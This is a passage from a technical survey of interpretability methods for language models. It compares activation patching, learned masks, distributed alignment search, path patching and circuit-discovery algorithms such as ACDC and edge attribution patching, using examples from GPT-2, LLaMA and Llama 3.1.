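The second lookup accounts for the answer "beer", which is correct for neither story. In layers 34 to 52, patching the last token transfers "first" from the alternate story, and the model then fetches the original story's first drink. After layer 56, the patch transfers the alternate's answer, "tea", in all 80 cases, so the second lookup must happen between layers 52 and 56. However, the alternate's drinks do not occur in the original, so this test, like the position triple for the box prompts, would not reveal a pointer to one particular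 drink.

Patching the selected directions and patching the whole vector both produced these results, so the directions were not needed to detect the pointer, probably because nothing else in that vector affects the answers to questions about such short stories. But the directions narrow down where in the vector the pointer is, and Prakash and colleagues could compare them with the model's weights. The heads whose query weights overlap most with the pointer's directions are in later layers, as expected if these heads use the pointer to find the drink.

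In another experiment, they used an alternate story that reversed the order of the characters and containers, and patched the vectors at those tokens. If the drink tokens then recompute their stored numbers, the pointer and the numbers it has to match change together, so the model should still find the same drink. If the drink tokens are frozen at their original activations, the pointer leads to the other drink. The model's answer changed only when they froze the drink tokens, and the change appeared in layers 20 to 34. Without freezing, an experimenter might have concluded that the patched tokens don't carry the order.

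A similar effect occurs when the story adds that one character can see what the other does. Patching only this sentence changes the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changes it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changes only when both places are patched together. A search restricted to the last token, like the one in LLaMA-13B, would miss such a step.

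The mechanism seems to extend beyond these stories. On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, patching the whole vector located the pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, but the directions that encode the pointer differed significantly from those in the simpler stories. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B also gave the predicted answers, though Prakash and colleagues tested only whole vectors in these models because of the computation required.

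### How selected and learned directions compare

The belief study used one way of choosing directions. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, *MIB*, compares several ways on the same variables, using targets from high-level causal models. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Answer" is the letter of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question, and "position" is that choice's place among the four. The easy questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the colour questions state the answer in the prompt.

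| Variable | Whole vector | DBM | DBM with PCA | DBM with autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science: answer | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Science: position | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Colours: answer | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Colours: position | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
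| Addition: carry | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |
| City: continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| City: country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| City: language | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |

A method can work despite a low average score across layers, because a variable may be present only in some of them. The best layer's score is slightly optimistic because it is the highest of many. For the answer letter, patching the whole vector already reaches 100% at the best layer, so a finer method cannot improve on that score. For the position of the answer to the colour questions, the best-layer score rises from 68% for the whole vector to 73% with a mask over standard dimensions and 91% with DAS.

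DAS has the highest average in every row, 3 to 11 points above the mask on standard dimensions. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions which cut across the standard dimensions are generally better units of analysis. But DAS also has far more parameters to fit, which could explain some of its lead. The comparison does not separate these two explanations, although the test prompts were not used for training. For the carry in Gemma 2 2B, the mask's best layer scores higher than DAS's (43% versus 35%), but both scores are at chance level.

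Replacing the standard dimensions with principal components or autoencoder features seldom helped. The mask on standard dimensions had a higher average than either alternative in every row except the one for position in science questions, where PCA did 3 points better. PCA may have done poorly on the colour questions because there were only about 100 training examples from which to compute the components. The autoencoder results are more disappointing, because researchers train autoencoders specifically to separate the concepts that a vector mixes. Mueller and colleagues did not tune any of the methods exhaustively, so small differences in the table may disappear with more tuning.

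They also returned to the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small and asked which parts carry the position of the repeated name and which carry the name itself. Their causal model predicts the size of the logit difference after a patch, and a lower squared error means a better match. The best division into whole heads assigned three heads to the position and one to the name, with errors of 2.45 and 2.82 respectively. A mask over dimensions within the heads reduced these errors to 2.22 and 2.35, and DAS reduced them to 2.20 and 2.08. Whole heads separate the two variables to some extent, but neither variable is confined to its own set of heads.

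### Gains from non-linear maps

All of the maps so far except the autoencoders' are linear. In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing language models held a competition based on *MIB*. One team entered two nonlinear extensions of DAS for locating variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One passes the activation through a small MLP and then a tanh function, which squeezes every value to between −1 and 1. The other, which the team called orthogonal, uses the tanh without the MLP.

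For the attributes of cities in Llama 3.1 8B, the orthogonal version averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, 9 to 12 points above DAS. At the best layers it reached 89%, 79% and 79%. The MLP version did no better, at 83%, 70% and 72%. Gains on the colour questions were smaller because DAS already did well there. In Llama, the MLP version raised the average for position from 77% to 81% and for the answer from 94% to 95%. On the carry, the orthogonal version scored 53%, against 54% for DAS.

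These gains may not come from non-linear representations in the model. Arad and colleagues explain that the MLP is active only during training. If the final map is close to linear, the method may be a better way to train DAS. Arad and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently expressive map could learn the variable itself, and ask for more controls to rule this out.

### Directions that work without normally being used

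Linear methods can also find a patch that works for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch along one direction can change the output as predicted even though the model does not use that direction to carry the variable. They call this an interpretability illusion. It combines two directions:

- A disconnected direction varies with the variable, but nothing later in the model reads it.
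- A dormant direction could affect the output, but stays the same whatever the variable's value.

Patching the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect, but patching along a diagonal between them does, because the difference between the two inputs along the disconnected direction then changes the activation along the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries x to the output. If the original input is x = 1 and the alternate is x = 5, patching along the diagonal between the first two units changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the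 alternate's output even though the third unit still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find two directions for the position of the repeated name, one in the MLP of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had not found that this MLP contributed much. Makelov and colleagues then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the patches. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the patch reversed the model's preference on average.

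| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching a single direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Without the direction's disconnected part, most of this effect disappeared. The effect of patching a direction in the residual stream largely remained under the same test. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLPs and less common in the residual stream, because an MLP's hidden layer has many more dimensions than its output. In GPT-2 small,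 3,072 hidden dimensions feed into 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden space is disconnected from the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test which removes the disconnected part of a direction also rejects good directions. They try it on the third unit of the small network, which does carry x. Part of that unit's direction is disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove this part and patch with the rest, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

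That figure depends on whether a direction is restored to length 1 after removing part of it makes it shorter. Wu and colleagues leave it at the reduced length. The test that Makelov and colleagues describe patches the subspace that the remainder spans, which means restoring the length. The activations then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. But the diagonal between the first two units passes too, because removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one in this network, which has only one output. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

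Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the small network. If we rotate its hidden layer, the diagonal plays the role of the third unit. But they argue that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues take an interchange accuracy of 4.2% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP, and so that there is no false discovery to explain. They point out that a patch can halve the log-odds without changing any answers, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same signal. They think a component that accounts for half of the logit difference matters, even if it takes two or three such components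 to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and required only that the patch produce the alternate's answer. An algorithm that returns the alternate's answer meets that requirement, so there could be many directions that succeed without showing anything about how the model stores facts. The earlier remedies also apply here: training on many pairs, testing on others, and including targets that differ from the alternate's answer.

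Masking singular vectors provides some protection that DAS lacks. In the small network, every activation lies along (1, 0, 1), so this is the only direction with a nonzero singular value, and the diagonal is never a candidate. The protection is only partial in a real model, because a direction that is dormant for one variable may still vary with others.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The illusion arises with linear maps, which are a small class. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, also allows nonlinear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any map is allowed, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm, so we would learn nothing about the network from a successful alignment.

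The carry in 17 + 25 illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the stream at the last token holds both numbers, but the model never computes a carry. A flexible enough map can compute the carry from the two numbers and store it as a separate coordinate. When we change that coordinate from 1 to 0, the map only has to return an activation that makes the model answer 32. The patch then succeeds even though the carry exists only in the map.

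Most researchers allow only linear maps, on the assumption that models store features as directions (the linear representation hypothesis). Sutter and colleagues accept that some assumption about how models encode information is necessary. Their dilemma is that the linear restriction can make a search miss variables that are in the model, as may have happened with the carry, but removing it leaves no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

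Held-out prompts expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned to compute the carry itself, because that map will also work on new sums. A better control is to fit the same map to a network with random weights, as Cao and colleagues did with their masks on BERT. If the map still succeeds, its success with the trained network is weak evidence that the network uses the variable.

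The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. The orthogonal map in the competition did not improve on DAS for the carry, so it evidently could not fit an arbitrary algorithm. The risk of fitting an arbitrary algorithm grows with the map's flexibility. It is smallest for a mask over whole heads, which only selects which of the model's own outputs to replace.

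## Activation patching: one component at a time or many together

A simpler way to choose heads is to patch each one alone and keep those with the largest effects. Researchers who do this usually call the prompt that shows the behaviour of interest the clean prompt, and the comparison prompt the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patch each component in turn from the clean run into a run on the corrupted prompt. They score it by comparing the logit difference D, the logit of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, in the clean, corrupted and patched runs:

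score = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The numerator is the component's indirect effect, which is the part of the prompt change's effect that passes through this component. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, but usage varies. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity a total effect, because a patch can alter everything downstream.

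A ranking needs a cut-off, and the ranking itself depends on the prompts. Zhang and Nanda tested the procedure on GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the sentence by changing only the repeated name, they found one of the three main heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first mention of both names instead, almost every version of the procedure found all three.

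### Restoring an answer and disturbing it

The procedure above restores a behaviour in a corrupted run. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and look for components whose replacement disturbs the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the first direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

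They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, disturbing the head, the neuron or the encoding of either word breaks the behaviour. But restoring just one of these brings the behaviour back only if it is the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects both words. Restoring therefore tends to favour late components that combine the results of earlier ones. A change desideratum whose target is the alternate's answer is also a restoring experiment, with the alternate as the clean prompt, so it cannot exclude the components that write the finished sum.

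Suppose now that two heads carry the value of x. The original prompt has x = 2 and y = 3, the alternate has x = 4, and the model answers 7 only if both heads carry 4. Patching either head alone leaves the answer at 5, so each head scores zero, but patching both changes the answer to 7. In the opposite direction, patching a 2 into either head changes the model's answer on the alternate prompt from 7 to 5. The table compares this rule with two others.

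| How the heads determine the answer | One head patched with 4 (answer was 5) | One head patched with 2 (answer was 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 only if both heads carry 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 if either head carries 4 | 7 | 7 |
| The majority of three heads decides | 5 | 7 |

For the first two rules, single patches find the heads if we test both directions, which only doubles the work. When the rule is a majority vote among three heads, patching any one head doesn't change the answer in either direction, but patching any two does.

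If patching a head leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information may still be in that head, because another head can contain it as well, as the first and third rules show. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to interpretability methods for non-experts, wrongly states that an unchanged output means the information was encoded elsewhere.

The output measure can also hide a component's contribution. If each of two heads moved the logit difference halfway from 5 to 7, neither would change the answer alone, but each would score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference over accuracy for exploration. Components can thus "work together" in two senses. Their effects may add up, in which case we can find them by patching one at a time with a continuous measure, or the effect of one may depend on whether we patch the other.

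### When the gradient is zero as well

A mask can patch both heads at once, but the optimiser first has to discover that it should. Let p and q be the patched shares of the two heads, and suppose that the logit of 7 minus the logit of 5 is

D = −4 + 8pq

With one head fully patched, D stays at −4, and with both it reaches +4. The derivative of D with respect to p is 8q, which is zero when nothing is patched. The gradient at that starting point therefore doesn't push an optimiser towards patching either head, just as testing each head alone shows no effect.

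If both heads start half patched, each derivative is 4, and gradient descent increases both shares. The sparsity penalty pushes them back down. With the square-root penalty and λ = 0.03, the shares grow if both start above about 0.015 and shrink if both start below it. So in this example, gradient descent succeeds from almost any partly patched start but fails if both heads start unpatched.

A hard threshold is worse, for example if the answer flips when both shares exceed 0.8 and D is constant below that point. The gradient is then zero at the half-patched start too, so the search fails unless it starts beyond the threshold. A transformer's logits vary smoothly, so the response is unlikely to be perfectly flat, but a saturated attention softmax can make it nearly flat. The starting weights therefore matter, but Davies and colleagues do not list them among the settings of their LLaMA-13B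 search.

### How often later components compensate

Redundancy of this kind is common in trained models. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer if everything else stays the same, with how much that logit actually fell.

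At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Part of this came from another attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally push the preferred answer down and did so less after the replacement. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers' direct effects changed. The model was trained without dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training), so dropout cannot be the general explanation for backup heads, although Wang and colleagues had suggested it as the explanation in GPT-2 small.

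The same thing happens with single heads on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair in several model families, using up to a million tokens per model. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this effect, but its size varied greatly between heads and between tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They reject any general rule for the amount of repair, such as "70% for all late heads".

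Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about the problem, because a head that loses 70% of its visible effect usually still stands out. But it can drop in a ranking, since a head that contributes 1.0 and is 70% repaired scores 0.3, below an unrepaired head that contributes 0.4. Rushing and Nanda also found heads with a sizeable direct effect whose replacement had no clear relation to the final logit. A search that patches one component at a time is most likely to miss these heads.

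Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head's output often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. This part of the effect involves no second head for a joint search to find.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in runs without patching. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. The cosine similarity of the two averages about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. So if a patch makes a layer write something stronger than usual, the next layer may remove part of it.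 GPT-2 does not show the pattern, and much of the practical advice on patching comes from experience with GPT-2, so that advice may be a poor guide to models that do show it.

None of these experiments tested heads that carry a variable's value. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda also used replacement activations from unrelated prompts, which mostly remove information. A desideratum usually supplies a specific different value, and backup heads may respond differently to a wrong value than to a missing one.

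Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and compared the joint effect with the sum of the layers' separate effects. At their peaks, the joint effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums. These figures are for the probability of the right answer. While that probability is small, it rises exponentially with the logit, so the scale may account for some of the excess. But across all their measures and kinds of corruption, the joint effect typically peaked at least 20% higher than the sum. They suggest two reasons: the layers may perform a computation that none can do alone, and a joint patch stops corrupted information from flowing between them.

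They still recommend starting with single layers and trying windows of layers only if the single-layer effects are small. A large effect from patching a window does not show which layers in it matter.

### The cost of exact and approximate scores

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues calculate in *AtP* (2024) that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, which is far too many to patch one by one.

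Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. With g for the gradient of the output measure with respect to a component's activation v, and v_a for its activation on the other prompt,

estimated effect = g · (v_a − v)

The method scores every component with only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Training a mask uses the same derivative, so if the mask starts with nothing patched, the first gradient from the desiderata is a set of attribution scores. Training then recalculates these scores after every step, as the patch grows.

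The table shows the compute needed for one pair of prompts and the 1,640 components of LLaMA-13B. E is the number of epochs of mask training.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 1,642 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Learning a mask | 2E | E |

A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so training a mask for E passes through the data takes about 4E forward passes per pair. This is less than exact patching requires as long as E is below about 410. At E = 100, the mask takes about a quarter as much computation, so training it at four values of λ removes the advantage. For a small set of candidates, such as the 40 heads of group A in the box task, exact patching takes less computation unless E is below about ten.

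Attribution patching takes by far the least compute, but it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the patch. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways this assumption makes it miss important components. If nearly all of a head's attention is already on one token, small changes to its query have almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though the full patch would move the attention elsewhere. A component's direct effect on the output may also oppose its effect through later components. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far too small.

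They reduce the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly, and the second by repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed each time. False alarms are less serious than missed components, because a researcher can check the highest-scoring components with exact patches but won't check one that wrongly scores near zero.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of attribution patching's error to nonlinearity in the rest of the network rather than in the patched component. The curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They add a second-order term to the estimate, which takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

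This would not help with the two heads, because in D = −4 + 8pq the second derivative with respect to each share alone is zero and the whole effect comes from the mixed term. Zhang and Wang's correction leaves out mixed terms when it scores components individually. They point out that the number of calculations needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components.

Another option is to patch random groups of components. Kramár and colleagues tested a method that includes each component in a group with a fixed probability, then compares the average effect of groups with and without that component. They designed it for effects that roughly add up, but it can also detect the pair. If each head is included with probability one half, groups with the first head have an average effect of 4 and groups without it have none. The method also works for a hard threshold, since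 it needs no gradient. However, patching half of a model's components at once would disturb almost everything else. If the probability is 1% instead, the average effect of groups with the first head falls to 0.08, which takes many more runs to distinguish from noise.

### Testing the claims for learned masks

Davies and colleagues argue that a mask is faster than brute-force patching, but they give no running times. The calculation above supports them only when there are many components and a moderate amount of training. Kramár and colleagues note that exact patching poses no performance problem for components as large as whole layers if the prompts are short. Most of the components in the LLaMA-13B search were single heads, which are far more numerous than layers, so a method that needs less compute helps more there, though a mask is still slower than attribution patching.

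Their other claim, that a mask finds components that work together, has a stronger argument behind it. The mask's loss depends on what the whole set does, whereas single scores contain no information about combinations. Davies and colleagues' experiment also gives the claim some support, since masks with too few components seldom changed the answer. But they counted right and wrong first digits, so the heads' effects may simply have added up until the answer changed. In that case, single patching with a logit difference might have found the same heads. Sharma and colleagues' filter heads are better evidence, because patching them one at a time often had too weak an effect, while patching all 79 together usually produced the target.

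A fair test would take the ten components in LLaMA-13B that score highest when patched one at a time, patch them together on the same held-out problems, and compare the resulting accuracy with the mask's 84% and 82%. The ranking should use both desiderata, for example by subtracting a component's unwanted effect in the invariance triples from its effect in the change triples. Otherwise the late MLPs that write the answer would probably dominate the list, as they did in the search with Value Dependence alone, and the comparison would reflect the difference in prompts rather than the difference in search method.

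### What single patching does better

Patching components one at a time gives each a score, including those that just miss the cut-off, whereas a rounded mask only lists the components it keeps. A head missing from that list may be irrelevant, redundant or slightly too weak for the chosen λ. The scores also have a sign, so they can identify heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name, and Zhang and Nanda detected both when they measured the logit difference. They missed one when they measured probability, because the right name's probability was already only 0.03 in the corrupted run and could hardly fall further. A mask trained to produce the right name would leave out such heads along with the irrelevant ones, because keeping them doesn't help produce that name.

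Single patching also requires no hypothesis about what the components do. The researcher needs only two prompts and a measure of the output, and doesn't have to specify a target for each combination of prompts, train anything or tune a penalty. Single patching is therefore a natural first step when nobody yet knows which subtasks the model performs.

Patching one component at a time can serve as a filter before training a mask on the highest-scoring components, much as Prakash and colleagues used path patching in the box task. The filter saves computation and narrows the search, but it would exclude two heads that matter only together, because each would score zero when patched alone.

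## Path patching and the search for connections

Activation patching replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, so a large effect does not show which of them use the information. A head in layer 7 may directly make an answer more likely, or it may change where a head in layer 9 attends. Path patching separates these routes by altering only the signal between two chosen components. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the indirect-object circuit by hand, and several algorithms now search for connections automatically. Most of them try to find the connections needed for a whole behaviour, whereas Davies and colleagues look for components with one stated role.

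### Patching the signal between two components

We first choose a sender and a receiver. The sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

1. Run the model on the original and the alternate input, and store all activations.
2. Run the original input again with the sender's output from the alternate run. Hold every other head at its original output, but recompute the MLPs.
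3. Record the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original input once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally. Read the change in the logit difference.

The other heads stay fixed in step 2, so the change cannot reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLPs, so a route that Wang and colleagues call direct may include MLPs. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the recorded input already determines the logits, so we can skip step 4.

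A two-layer network shows how path patching differs from patching a whole component. The first layer adds 2x to the input x, and the second layer adds the square of the value it reads from the stream. For x = 1 the stream goes from 1 to 3 to 12, and for x = 2 it goes from 2 to 6 to 42. The table shows the result of patching the first layer's output from x = 2 into the run on x = 1.

| Where we patch the first layer's output | Second layer reads | Second layer adds | Final output |
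|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Only on the way to the output | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Only on the way to the second layer | 5 | 25 | 28 |
| Everywhere | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Patching the first layer everywhere raises the output by 18, with 16 coming through the second layer and 2 directly. The two effects add up to the total because the routes meet only in the final sum. If the routes met inside a nonlinear layer, their effects would generally not add up this way.

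*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. It duplicates components so that every path has its own copy of the input. A hypothesis lists the important paths. All other paths receive the alternate input, and the output should not change if the hypothesis is right. Real models have too many paths to list individually. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one head or none, and through the MLP or around it. This gives about 10^17 paths, even before we separate token positions.

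Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the usual explanation of induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. To do this, it relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the simplest version of this explanation accounted for only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the prediction loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 49%. The added paths helped a lot in explaining the induction heads' queries and values but hardly at all in explaining their keys, so the keys must use information from further back in the text.

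### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has to complete the sentence about Mary and John with the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and used the heads they found at each step as the receivers for the next step. For the alternate inputs, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones.

| Receiver | Heads found | Role | Main evidence for the role |
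|---|---|---|---|
| Final stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers | Attend to the right name and copy it |
| Final stream | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Name movers' queries | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition | Without their signal, name movers attend more to the repeated name |
| S-inhibition heads' values | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token | Attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence |
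| S-inhibition heads' values | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Behave as induction heads on repeated random text |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | Less clear duplicate-token and induction heads | Similar but more diffuse attention |
| Induction heads' keys | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token | Attend to the token just before |
| Final stream, name movers disabled | Eight heads | Backup name movers | Affect the logits more once the name movers are gone |

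Path patching produced the second column of this table, but the roles came from other experiments. Wang and colleagues say they left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also disabled all three name movers together, expecting the circuit to fail. The logit difference fell by just 5%, so they repeated the path patching and only then found the backup heads.

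The four S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one about the repeated name ("avoid John") and one about its place in the sentence ("avoid the second name"). Wang and colleagues built alternate prompts to separate the two. Replacing every name with a random one removes information about the name but keeps the positions intact. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but keeps the repeated name the same. They then patched in the heads' outputs from each kind of prompt and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

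| Signal about the name | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With p = 1 or −1 for an unchanged or reversed position signal, and n = 1, 0 or −1 for an unchanged, random or reversed name signal, the table approximately follows

logit difference = 2.31p + 0.99n

Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. The researchers then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads in the same way. Changing the position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as it had with the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. In terms of desiderata, these heads passed a change test for position and an invariance test for the name. Wang and colleagues wrote the tests by hand for heads they had already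 found, without using an optimiser.

The 26 heads retain 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit is replaced by averages. A 13-head version that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three less clear heads comes even closer to the full model. But the circuit is not complete. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, leaving their logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

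The roles also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeated the other name raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence instead contained the name that was already repeated, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

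### ACDC's pruning loop

Conmy and colleagues developed the ACDC algorithm to automate this tracing. It measures the effect of each removal with the KL divergence, which indicates how far the reduced graph's predictions are from the full model's.

1. Start with all the edges, and sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Patch the edge with its signal from the alternate input, along with every edge removed so far.
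4. If the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With τ = 0.01, a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all be acceptable, although together they raise it by 9.

The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges deliver the same information and either one is enough, ACDC removes the first one it tests and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this kind of instability with 75 ACDC circuits for a simple copying task in five models, using tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common. The circuits' edges differed between bands and between repeated runs on the same band. But edges found for only one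 band also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So two circuits with different edges may perform the same computation.

The same study found that the way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. Keeping all these edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

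### Estimating the effect of every edge

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching's linear estimate to edges. For an edge from u to v,

score = (a_u − a_u′) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a_u′ are the sender's outputs on the original and alternate inputs, a_v is the receiver's input, and m is the output measure, such as a logit difference. The sender's output is one of the terms that add up to the receiver's input. The gradient at that input therefore shows how m would respond to a small change in the signal from u. Scoring every edge this way takes the same three passes as scoring every component, whereas ACDC needs one run per edge.

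The estimate fails if the gradient at the original input is unrepresentative of the gradients between the two inputs. Suppose m equals a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the signal is 2 on the original input and 0 on the alternate, patching lowers m by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between the two inputs. At 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying by the signal's change of 2 gives 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 1.

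The combination, EAP-IG, comes in two versions. One moves the input embeddings in steps from the alternate prompt to the original and lets the network compute everything else. The other moves the activations of one layer at a time, so the amount of computation also grows with the number of layers. With five steps, a model of 32 layers needs about 5 gradient calculations for the first version and 160 for the second. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend EAP-IG as the default method in their software library and describe ACDC as needing substantially more computation.

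### Learned masks over edges

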